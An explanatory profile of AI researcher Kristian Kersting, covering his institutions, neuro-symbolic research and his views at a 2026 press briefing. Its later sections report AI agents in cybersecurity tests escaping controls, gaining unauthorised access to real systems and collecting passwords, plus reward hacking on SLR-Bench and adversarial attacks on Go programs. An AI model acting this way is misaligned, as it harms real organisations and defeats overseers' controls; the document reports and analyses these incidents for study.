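# Kristian Kersting: research, the Reasonable AI cluster and public positions on AI

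## Who is Kristian Kersting, and what does he lead?

Kristian Kersting is a German computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). He is best known for his work on statistical relational AI, which combines logic with probability so that a computer can reason under uncertainty about many objects and their relations. He runs a university lab and a department at a national research centre, and helps lead a state-wide AI centre and a seven-year research programme called Reasonable Artificial Intelligence. For general readers, he co-edited an introductory book on machine learning and for a time wrote a regular newspaper column on AI.

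Most of today's well-known AI systems are built on neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between these units until the network's outputs fit the data. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text. It can then answer questions, write code or act as an agent. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Kersting uses neural networks too, but much of his research is about what to combine them with. The programme he co-leads is based on the view that scaling alone is not enough.

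Kersting studied computer science in Freiburg and received his doctorate there in 2006 under Luc De Raedt, with whom he later wrote a textbook on statistical relational AI. According to his published CV, he spent 2007 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the robotics researcher Leslie Kaelbling, then led a group at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied research, from 2008 to 2012. He then spent a year as junior professor in the University of Bonn's agriculture faculty and four years as associate professor for data mining at TU Dortmund. He moved to Darmstadt in 2017 and has held his current chair since 2019.

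In 2019 Kersting received the first German AI Award, worth 100,000 euros. In 2024 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, elected him a Fellow for his work on statistical relational AI and on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with explicit rules or logic. The society elects only five to ten Fellows a year. Kersting was the only one that year who worked in Europe, according to *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow*, an announcement by DFKI, the national research centre where he heads a department.

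### The lab, the state centre and the DFKI department

The institutions where Kersting holds posts share people and subjects but have different roles. The lab is his own research group. The state centre, hessian.AI, provides professorships and computers, DFKI has closer ties to companies, and the cluster adds public money for a shared programme with a fixed end date.

The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) Lab is part of TU Darmstadt's computer science department. Kersting describes its goal as computers that learn about the world as quickly and flexibly as people do. The lab studies how a system can learn from less data and with less human help, use knowledge that people already have, and produce results that are physically plausible or understandable to a person. The lab also contributes to Soofi S, a European AI model.

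hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a much bigger affair. Thirteen universities in the state of Hesse founded it in August 2020 as a joint institution with its main site at TU Darmstadt, and Kersting has been a co-director from the beginning. The state promised 38 million euros for a five-year development phase, along with 20 additional professorships, as TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records. The ministry later handed over a funding notice for 12 million euros, though its announcement, *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI*, does not make clear whether this comes on top of the 38 million. By then the centre had more than 60 academic members and had won about 19 million euros of federal money for one of Germany's four AI service centres, which give researchers and companies access to computing and advice.

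hessian.AI is to supply the machines on which the cluster's researchers train their models. The main one is a supercomputer named fortytwo. It has 79 nodes with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, 632 in all, according to *Infrastructure*, hessian.AI's description of its equipment. The A100 came out in 2020. Total investment was around 30 million euros, and start-ups and established companies may use the system as well as scientists. These figures date from about 2023, when hessian.AI was planning two more expansion stages, so the machine may now be larger.

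Kersting has headed the Foundations of Systems AI department at the Darmstadt laboratory of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) since 2022. The department studies how to build a single AI system out of several different algorithms and how to describe their interactions mathematically. DFKI is a separate organisation with sites in several cities and many partners in industry. Hesse planned to spend six million euros over three years on setting up the Darmstadt laboratory, according to a release on the science news service idw.

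DFKI's *Foundations of Systems AI* gives Kersting's example of a road sign that reads 120 km/h. Deep learning can recognise the sign very well, but to conclude that it makes no sense in a small village, a system also needs knowledge about villages and speed limits. Researchers usually represent that kind of knowledge with logic and probability, which developed separately from deep learning. A self-driving car would need the two approaches to work together, even when the camera image is unclear and the map is out of date.

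### The Reasonable AI cluster

Reasonable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) is a Cluster of Excellence, a large university research programme selected in a national competition and funded by Germany's federal and state governments. It grew out of The Third Wave of AI, a Darmstadt project that the Hessian science ministry funded from 2021 to 2025. Kersting coordinated that project with Mira Mezini, Jan Peters and Stefan Roth, according to *3AI*. The plan for a cluster was public by February 2024, when TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) named the universities of Würzburg, Frankfurt and Bonn as partners. The final partners are Würzburg, Frankfurt, Tübingen, Bremen and Saarland University, but not Bonn.

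On 22 May 2025, TU Darmstadt (2025) announced that RAI had won funding. A commission made up of experts and the federal and state science ministers approved 70 of 98 proposals. TU Darmstadt had led or co-led three of the proposals and succeeded with two, RAI and The Adaptive Mind, a cluster on human behaviour and cognition. Funding runs from 2026 to 2032. The federal and state governments are providing 539 million euros a year for all the clusters, but the university's announcement doesn't include a figure for RAI. An even split would give each cluster about 7.7 million euros a year, or 54 million over the seven years. Actual grants differ, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

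Kersting leads RAI jointly with Mira Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach, both professors of computer science at TU Darmstadt. Mezini co-directs hessian.AI with him. Rohrbach holds a Humboldt Professorship, a German award meant to bring leading researchers from abroad, and works on multimodal learning, in which one model handles several kinds of input such as images and text. Mezini remains a co-spokesperson, although Schäfer (2026), in *Hamburg’s First Mayor Peter Tschentscher Visits the Cluster of Excellence RAI*, mentions only Kersting and Rohrbach in that role, apparently because they gave the presentation that day. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which coordinates the clusters, lists all three leaders and 18 other researchers in its project record, *EXC 3057*. Of these 21 people, 16 work at Darmstadt and one at each of the five partner universities.

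The cluster uses "reasonable" to mean both sensible in what a system consumes and able to reason. Exzellenzstrategie's *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, the funding programme's official summary, criticises current deep learning for needing such large models and so much data and computing that only a few big companies can afford it. RAI wants systems that need less and respect data protection. It also wants them to have common sense and the ability to abstract, so that they can cope with situations unlike those in their training data. The summary's example of a system without these abilities is a Go program that can beat the world champion but still fall for simple tricks. Finally, RAI wants models that keep improving through interaction with the world, whereas developers now retrain their models often, at high cost, to keep them up to date.

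The cluster divides its work among four research labs, which it describes in *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*. Programmers once had to write instructions close to machine code, until high-level languages let far more people build complicated programs. The Systemic AI lab hopes to do something similar for AI, with programming languages in which a developer can assemble a system from neural and symbolic modules and still change it after release. It also plans to redesign databases and user interfaces so that AI systems can learn from how people use them.

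Research in Observational AI covers the modules themselves and the gap that the road sign illustrates. It looks at how to connect perception with reasoning and how to add common-sense knowledge to models that learn from data. This area includes the field closest to Kersting's own research.

The Active AI lab studies agents that learn by doing. It trains them with reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in virtual environments with simulated physics. Over time, the agents should need less outside supervision and eventually set their own learning goals. The researchers hypothesize that the right built-in assumptions about the world will let an agent learn from less data and apply what it has learned to new tasks.

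The Challenging AI lab builds the tests the cluster wants to use to measure its progress. Its starting material includes Winograd problems, where the reader must work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and Kandinsky patterns, pictures of simple shapes that follow a hidden rule. Language models had largely mastered the original Winograd problems before the cluster began, so the tests' usefulness depends more on the lab's plan to extend such puzzles to images and to systems that keep learning.

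### The first year

RAI started on 1 January 2026 and received its first official guest, the mayor of Hamburg, on 16 January. Schäfer writes that the visitors saw a demonstration of computer vision that detects movement in real time and reports its direction and speed. In March the cluster was looking for up to four postdoctoral researchers, one for each lab, to help set up and coordinate the labs. The advert, *Research Associate / PostDoc (up to 4 positions)* (2026), is on the site of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

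Several professors have arrived since. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, one of RAI's listed researchers, came from the RIKEN institute in Japan on 1 June, according to TU Darmstadt's *New to the department* (2026). He works on Bayesian methods, which treat learning as updating probabilities when new data come in, and so fit the cluster's interest in continuous learning. Also in June, the mathematician and computer scientist Michał Pilipczuk won a Humboldt Professorship at Darmstadt, which the university expects to benefit RAI in particular. Amir Shaikhha came from Edinburgh on 1 July to work on faster and more energy-efficient AI systems, according to TU Darmstadt's *New to the Department* (2026). He is a member of hessian.AI, but the DFG does not list him among the cluster's researchers.

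TU Darmstadt has advertised a professorship for "Ethical and Safe AI", with an active role in RAI, for someone who develops systems that act in line with human values and stay controllable in uncertain or dangerous situations. Much of that work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. The advert (TU Darmstadt, *Department of Computer Science*) also covers fairness and explainable AI. The computer science department's published news up to the end of September 2026 reports the arrivals of Khan and Shaikhha but no appointment to this chair.

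Kersting was due to give a talk, "Reasonable AI", at the Georg-Speyer-Haus, a research institute in Frankfurt, on 10 August. The department scheduled a lecture by Leslie Kaelbling, his former supervisor at MIT, for 2 October to open a new annual series with the cluster's support. Kaelbling is now a fellow of RAI and was due to speak about robots that receive goals from people and choose the most effective action for the situation, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *How Robots Make Sensible Decisions*.

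The cluster's first prominent research results came in July 2026, when two papers with RAI support won awards at international conferences. One, by Mark Rothermel, Marcus Kornmann, Marcus Rohrbach and Anna Rohrbach, presents VeriTaS, a test for automated fact-checking. A fixed test loses its value once its claims appear in the training data of new language models, so VeriTaS adds new claims from professional fact-checkers every quarter. It now holds 25,000 claims in 54 languages. The other paper presents FlashSAC, a reinforcement learning method for robots. FlashSAC reuses past experience, which saves simulation time but often makes training unstable, so it limits how far errors can grow inside the network. It cut training time for a walking humanoid robot from hours to minutes. Kersting is not an author of either paper. The older Third Wave project also helped fund FlashSAC, which has 13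 authors, and two professorship programmes helped fund VeriTaS, so it is hard to say how much the new cluster contributed to either result.

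## How does his research join logic, probability and neural networks?

Kersting began combining logic and probability as a doctoral student in Freiburg, more than twenty years before the cluster started. His lab later added neural networks, which can turn images and text into a form that logical rules can use. The cluster's argument against relying on scale builds on this work, but the AI results of 2026 have made parts of that argument harder to defend.

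### General rules with probabilities attached

Logic is good at expressing general rules, such as "smokers get cancer", which covers every smoker. But in strict logic, one healthy smoker makes the rule false, and you can't express that it holds only some of the time. Markov logic networks, a method from Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos that Kersting has also used, solve this by giving each rule a weight, so that a situation that breaks a rule becomes less likely instead of impossible. If the smoking rule has a weight of 2, each healthy smoker makes a situation about 7.4 times (e²) less likely, all else being equal.

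Ordinary probabilistic models handle uncertainty well but have trouble expressing general rules. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. A network for how height is inherited in one family has a node for Ann's height, another for Brian's, and so on. Another family needs a new network, even though heredity works the same way. In *Bayesian Logic Programs* (2001), Kersting and De Raedt describe the same problem with a model of a computer network, because it must be revised whenever a machine joins or leaves.

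They solved this by writing the pattern down once, as a logical rule that a person's height depends on the heights of the mother and father. They then attached a probability distribution to the rule. In their simplified example, people with unknown parents are 175 cm tall on average. A child's expected height is the average of the parents' heights, with a standard deviation of about 7.7 cm. Given a list of who is whose parent, the computer can build the right Bayesian network for any family.

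The family tree in the paper's example comes from a stud farm, and in it Ann is John's great-grandmother along three separate lines of descent. Without further information, John's expected height is 175 cm. If Ann is 165 cm tall, it falls to 171.25 cm. Each line passes on an eighth of Ann's 10 cm difference from the average, so the three lines together lower John's expected height by 3.75 cm.

### Lifted inference: counting people instead of listing them

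In a group of 1,000 people, a short rule about pairs of friends applies to a million ordered pairs, and a simple program would handle each pair separately. Lifted inference instead computes probabilities for a whole group of interchangeable objects at once.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an epidemic in a town. During an epidemic each person has a 60% chance of being sick, and otherwise a 5% chance. A doctor examines ten people and finds that two are sick. The two explanations compare as follows:

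- Epidemic: 0.1 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.000024
- No epidemic: 0.9 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.001493

The probability of an epidemic is only about 1.6%, its share of the total. It rises to 31% with three sick people and to 92.8% with four. It makes no difference which people are sick, so a table of all possible answers needs only one row for each possible number of sick people. For ten people, that is 11 rows, from zero to ten, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of sick and healthy people. For 100 people, the table needs 101 rows, while the number of combinations has 31 digits.

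A person can see this symmetry at once, but in a large model the computer has to find it. Kersting, Ahmadi and Natarajan (2012), in *Counting Belief Propagation*, a paper first presented in 2009, showed a simple way to do so. They started from belief propagation, a standard method in which the parts of a model repeatedly exchange messages about probabilities. Their algorithm looks for parts that would send identical messages:

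1. It gives each variable one of three colours, for "known to be true", "known to be false" and "unknown".
2. The variables send their colours to the factors, which are the pieces of the model that link variables together. Each factor sends back a record of the colours it received.
3. Variables with the same records stay in one group, and the others get new colours. This repeats until no new groups appear.
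4. The computer runs belief propagation on the groups, and takes into account how many identical messages each one stands for.

In a chain of three unknown variables with identical links, the two ends form one group because each has one neighbour, while the middle has two. Merging the variables in each group produces a smaller model. Kersting and his co-authors proved that this model gives the same results as ordinary belief propagation on the full one. In their experiments, using the smaller model was often faster by orders of magnitude.

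The method helps less when evidence makes the individuals differ. If six of the ten people in the epidemic example have had a vaccine, the computer has to count the vaccinated and unvaccinated separately, which gives 7 × 5 = 35 cases. If each person has a different risk because of age and medical history, each forms a separate group, and the computer has to consider all 1,024 combinations again. Detailed data about real people can easily have this effect.

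The results can also be inexact. Belief propagation guarantees correct probabilities only if the links in the model form no loops, and grouping doesn't change that. *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference* (2011) adds that the lifted versions of belief propagation ignore dependencies between individuals that an exact answer needs. The exact lifted methods available then still had to go through the objects one by one in some cases.

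### SLASH: learning digits from their sums

All of these methods assume that someone has already described the world in facts such as "Ann is 165 cm tall". Neuro-symbolic AI uses a neural network for that step. Kersting's lab developed SLASH, a programming language that trains the network and applies the logical rules in one system. *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a standard task in which each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their sum, without labels for the individual digits.

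Suppose the label is 4. For the first image, the half-trained network gives a probability of 60% to 1, 30% to 2 and 10% to 7. For the second, it gives 50% to 3, 40% to 2 and 10% to 8. A logic solver lists the pairs that add up to 4. Only two of them have any probability here, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, so the system's probability for the correct sum is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42

The goal of training is to raise this number. For each digit the first image might show, SLASH takes the probability that the second image shows the digit that would complete the sum, subtracts the probabilities of the digits that would complete it for the other candidates, and divides by 0.42. The 1 gets (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.42, or about +0.24, and the 2 gets −0.24. The 7 gets −2.1, because no digit can be added to 7 to make 4. SLASH passes these values back through the network to adjust its connections, as with an ordinary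 error signal. A single sum can fit several pairs of digits, but thousands of examples together rule out the wrong readings. For instance, a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, and 18 only from two nines.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, but there are 633 ways for four digits to add up to 16. SLASH therefore prunes a digit once the network assigns it a very low probability, keeping enough candidates to cover 99% of the probability. The table compares SLASH with three similar systems from other groups. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

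| System | Accuracy, two digits | Time per epoch | Accuracy, four digits | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLASH with pruning | 98.6% | 17 s | 98.7% | 1 min 35 s |
| SLASH without pruning | 98.8% | 24 s | 98.8% | 51 min 49 s |
| DeepProbLog | 98.5% | 8 min 3 s | 98.2% | 34 min 54 s |
| NeurASP | 98.1% | 3 min 13 s | 98.0% | 15 h 29 min |
| Scallop | 99.0% | 54 min 10 s | 97.5% | 21 h 10 min |

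All five systems read the digits well, so the main difference is speed. With four digits, the researchers stopped NeurASP and Scallop after one epoch because full training would have taken almost a week. Pruning helps only after the network has learned something, so the first epoch with four digits took more than 13 minutes and the later ones about 14 seconds each.

SLASH was more accurate than a purely neural system but took much longer to train. On ShapeWorld4, a set of images of simple shapes, it raised average precision from 85% to 95%, while training took about 15.5 hours instead of 2.6. On the more complex CLEVR images, the gain was only about two percentage points, and training took more than five days instead of one. Some of the extra time came from the probability models SLASH used in these tests, not from the logic. On real photographs, SLASH did slightly better than Scallop on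 short questions like those in its training data, but on the longest questions it found 65% of the correct objects, compared with Scallop's 77%.

Neural networks run on graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, whereas ordinary logic solvers run on a computer's main processor. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, describe the lab's next system, which translates the logic program into a kind of neural network so that the neural and logic parts can both run on graphics chips. They report answers about a thousand times faster than the earlier method on a task in which drones have to plan routes that obey aviation law. They also used the system to fine-tune language models with logical rules. The translation works only for logic programs whose rules contain no circular dependencies.

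Other researchers have since found that much of the delay came from inefficient code. The 30,000 examples in the two-digit task have only 19 possible sums, so the version of NeurASP that Rader and Russo (2026) describe in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* calls the logic solver 19 times and stores the results. It also processes many combinations at once, and they report that it is several orders of magnitude faster than SLASH. The speedup makes much larger tasks practical, although each additional digit can still multiply the number of combinations by almost ten.

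### Can language models find the rule themselves?

In the digit task, people supply the rule for addition and the network only has to learn to read the digits. The cluster's researchers also want AI that can form its own abstractions. Their proposal, as the DFG summarises it, calls for solving the underlying problems "rather than relying on brute-force scaling of resources". It mentions that ChatGPT can write a long, coherent text on a complex topic but still lack simple common sense. The funding decision came in May 2025, so the example refers to models that are now well out of date.

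Kersting's lab has built SLR-Bench, a test of whether language models can find rules. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) presents the test, which is based on a classic puzzle about trains. The model receives a description of a set of trains, with their directions, east or west, and the colour, length and other properties of each car. It then has to write the shortest rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. One of the easiest tasks has just two trains, and the eastbound one has a long car. Later levels have more trains, more properties and longer rules, some of which involve arithmetic or recursion.

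A program first generates the hidden rule and then creates trains to match it, so the researchers can make as many new tasks as they like. Another program runs the model's answer and checks it against every train. The benchmark has about 19,000 tasks, including 1,000 for testing, on 20 levels. The researchers divide the levels into four tiers, from basic to hard.

Model size made little difference in the 2025 tests. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 3.8 out of 20, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 5.6. GPT-4.5 solved 1% of the hard tasks, and running it on the whole test cost 576 dollars. Reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, did far better. OpenAI's o3 solved 45% of the hard tasks and GPT-5 solved 46%. The heading given to these results, "LLMs Can't Do Induction at Scale", is too strong when some models solve nearly half of the hardest tier. More computation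 per answer is also a form of scaling, so the results are evidence against relying on more parameters but don't show that more computing power is useless.

The lab has published newer scores in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. As of July 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led the hard tier with 54%, followed by GPT-5 with 50% in what seems to be a new run. Costs had also fallen. GPT-5 Mini solved 44% of the hard tasks, and its full test cost 28 dollars, compared with 207 dollars for o3, which had a similar score. The leaderboard included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show whether the hard tier is still difficult.

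The leaderboard also counts how often models take a shortcut, listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west) instead of finding a rule. A checker that only compares directions will accept such a list, so this is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. The lab catches it by renaming the trains and checking again, since only a real rule still works. One version of GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut in 368 of 1,000 tasks, the full GPT-5 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports training experiments from the same lab in which the simple checker caused models to develop such shortcuts and the renaming test eliminated them.

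The best argument for a hybrid approach on this benchmark comes from outside Darmstadt. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents about 100 examples of a language model's attempts at the tasks. The agents used them to write ordinary search programs that run without a language model. Claude Code's program cost about four dollars to produce and solved 46.8% of the hard tasks, roughly as many as GPT-5 had. A language model with up to 32 attempts per task solved 34.4% alone and 58.0% in combination with the search programs. Symbolic search clearly helps here, but a language model wrote the search programs, so better language models may increasingly build such tools for themselves.

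### Go, mathematics and the case for scaling

The cluster's example of a champion Go program that falls for simple tricks is broadly right, though the evidence comes from a different program than the one that beat the champions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023. AlphaGo, which defeated the champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, was never public, so outsiders could not try the attack on it.

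"Easily" is true only once someone knows the trick, which the researchers needed a lot of computing to find. But the weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained attackers could still beat all of them. Go programs are not language models, but the example shows that excellent average performance can hide a gap that no competent human player would have.

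The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened that proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. It is hard to see how a system with no capacity for abstraction could produce such results, though the proofs provide little evidence about common sense in everyday situations.

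A supporter of neuro-symbolic AI could reply that many of these results relied on a symbolic system. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, came with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically. This makes a long AI proof much easier to trust, because human readers may miss an error in it. A model can also use a checker to test its attempts as it works, or receive rewards from one in training. But Lean does not come up with the new construction. It also checks only the formal statement it receives, so people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the original conjecture. The results therefore support combining neural networks with logic, but with the neural network supplying the ideas, including the kind of abstraction that the cluster's proposal found lacking.

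Progress in training language models also shows little sign of slowing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This counts against the idea that the approach has reached its limits, but it is weaker evidence that more computing and data are enough on their own. If progress is faster than their usual effect would predict, better training methods are probably part of the reason.

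## What does he say about AI's abilities and risks?

Kersting set out his view of AI's risks at a press briefing on 25 August 2026. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test. The other two researchers at the briefing were Jonas Geiping, who leads a group in Tübingen that works on safe and efficient learning, and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg. The machine-made transcript from the organiser, Science Media Center Germany (*Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026), garbles some names and sentences, but the three researchers' positions are clear enough.

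### Neither euphoria nor alarm

Kersting argues that harm and benefit often come from the same ability. A model that helps a beginner to program can also help someone write malware, and one that explains medicine to a layperson can help someone else cheat the health system. Systems that carry out many steps on their own can raise productivity but also the risk of unforeseen errors, especially when no human checks the steps. He wants neither euphoria nor alarm. He thinks there is still little evidence of either harms or benefits across society, and that the outcome depends on how countries regulate AI and whether they help to build it.

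Lauscher argued that risk grows when people connect more capable models to the internet and to thousands of tools. Kersting asked whether anyone had measured this. He said researchers can still detect gender bias in models, but it may be shrinking. Lauscher agreed that the risks are not the only thing growing. Her point was that models now do more and influence more of people's decisions, so mistakes have wider consequences.

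Nobody at the briefing offered a measurement of the risk to society as a whole, but there are some numbers for one narrower risk. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These tests instruct a model to attack something, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Geiping said that none of the summer's incidents had caused damage. That is a generous assessment, because in one of Anthropic's cases the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and in another its malicious code ran on 15 real systems.

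Kersting also warned that companies have reasons to dramatise. A lot of investors' money depends on future profits, and firms preparing to list on the stock market benefit if their models look powerful. He said he didn't want to allege this in every case. Lauscher made a similar point about the incident reports, which bring the companies publicity as well as embarrassment.

The suspicion of commercial motives is reasonable, but it explains little about this summer's incidents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first and attributed it to an autonomous AI system without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said only afterwards that one of its models was responsible. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own tests. Commercial motives may affect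 how a company describes such events, but the evidence that these events happened doesn't come only from companies.

Kersting's most reassuring argument is that an AI model can explain how to do something without being able to do it. It can explain how to bake a pizza, but it can't bake one without an oven. A model that can explain how to build a biological weapon has no arms or laboratory to build it with. He concludes that governments can regulate AI in fairly traditional ways, by deciding where people may use which systems. A model that helps to run a factory machine, for example, may not need any knowledge of biology.

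This works well for the factory but less well for weapons, because the person asking may have the equipment to make them. Geiping pointed out that developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, but that it is hard to separate from the basic biology that medicine needs, and that a model with internet access can look up what it lacks. In the digital world, the gap between knowing how to do something and doing it is narrower still. Deciding where to use a system is a safeguard only if the system stays there, and in one of Anthropic's incidents, the model set up the outside accounts it needed for its attack by itself.

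### Motives and crash barriers

When Geiping said that the models had broken into Hugging Face because they were motivated to solve their test tasks, Kersting interrupted. He said that motivation implies self-interest and some kind of self-awareness, and that nobody knows whether these systems have either. He had already objected to the term "break out" because it suggests that a system knows it is locked in.

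He then compared the incidents to a crash test at the TÜV, Germany's vehicle inspection service. If a car went through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask what was wrong with the safety precautions, not marvel at how capable the car was. Kersting complained that the press rarely discussed the AI tests in this way.

The developers confirm his main factual claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the day after the briefing, states that the models ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, although its models kept their safety training. Both companies do this deliberately to measure what a model can do without restrictions. The press did not entirely miss the reduced safeguards, since Axios reported them on the day OpenAI disclosed its role.

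Kersting also said that Anthropic had explicitly told its models to try to get out. Anthropic's account contradicts this. Anthropic says its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and asked the model to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and that internet access was open by mistake. Kersting mentioned Hugging Face immediately afterwards, which was OpenAI's case, so he may have confused the two, but his claim doesn't match OpenAI's account either. OpenAI says it asked its models to attack a piece of test software and had set up controls to keep them off the internet. The models got around those controls without any human directing them to.

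The crash-test comparison is still right in many ways. OpenAI later found, in the same kind of test, that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT for ordinary customers. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Better barriers would probably have prevented the worst of what happened.

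But a car in a crash test doesn't look for a gap in the wall. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised and then carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after its reasoning identified the target as real, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the two models faced different situations.

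Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later, more informative experiment. Anthropic took 80 of its real training environments in which a model could earn the reward by cheating, or had already done so, and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulated tests, this model tended to leave its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The barriers were the same each time and only the training differed, so the model itself (the car, in Kersting's terms) matters as well as the barriers (the wall).

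Anthropic's own judgement moved in this direction. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, six days after the briefing, it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Geiping replied to Kersting that the word hardly matters. A system with a task will often pursue instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps that help to complete it. Getting online and looking for the answers on another company's servers were both such steps, and neither requires consciousness. The evidence fits this description. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's case fits less clearly, because some agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting access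 and passwords for the whole group. But a group of agents can drift away from its instructions even if none of them has a self.

Reward hacking, which Kersting's own lab studies, is a better term than "motivation" because researchers can explain it without attributing an inner life to the model. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary cause of the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were looking for solutions to copy. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Kersting is right to reject human vocabulary for AI, but the risk is just as large when it is described in other terms.

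Geiping also claimed that the incidents depended on greater ability, because models from half a year earlier could not have worked on such a problem for long enough. This is convincing for OpenAI's models, which combined several previously unknown security flaws over a period of days. Greater ability does make strong barriers less reliable. But the claim doesn't hold for Anthropic's models, which used basic techniques and came through a connection that someone had left open. A fourth case, which Anthropic discovered later, dates back to January 2026 and concerns an early Claude Opus 4.6. Weak barriers had therefore already failed more than half a year before the briefing.

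### Can developers write values down as rules?

A journalist asked whether developers could put values into a model in machine-readable form. Geiping said no, because nobody can enter a rule into a neural network directly. Instead, developers train a language model on many examples of good behaviour and hope the behaviour carries over to new situations.

Kersting disagreed. He said this might describe what the companies do, but neuro-symbolic AI and his cluster exist to combine rules with neural networks. He gave two examples from his lab.

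The first is LlavaGuard, which Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built to check images against a written policy that the user supplies. The standard policy has nine categories, such as violence, nudity and self-harm, and lists what an image may and may not show in each. LlavaGuard returns a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a short explanation. A user in a country where cannabis is legal can change the policy's text on drugs and get a different verdict on the same picture.

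For this to work, the researchers had to stop the model from memorising which pictures are bad. They took images that people had rated unsafe, rewrote the policy to allow the category in question, and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model can get both versions right only by taking the policy into account.

On 824 test cases, the larger LlavaGuard model reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 72.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on safe and unsafe images, so a checker that calls everything safe gets only 50%. The published scores imply that LlavaGuard was right in about 89% of the cases with a rewritten policy, GPT-4o in 82% and ImageGuard, a rival checker, in 17%. The right answer in these cases is always "safe", which helps a lenient checker, and GPT-4o was lenient in general. It caught only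 56% of the unsafe images, while LlavaGuard caught 91%. When people reviewed LlavaGuard's verdicts on other image collections, they agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the explanations.

LlavaGuard shows that people can write down a rule, change it later and get different behaviour without retraining. That is useful, and more than Geiping allowed for in his answer. But LlavaGuard is itself a neural network that learned to apply policies from 4,571 examples, as Geiping described, and it still gets roughly one case in eleven wrong. It can filter an image generator's output, but it doesn't change what the generator tends to produce.

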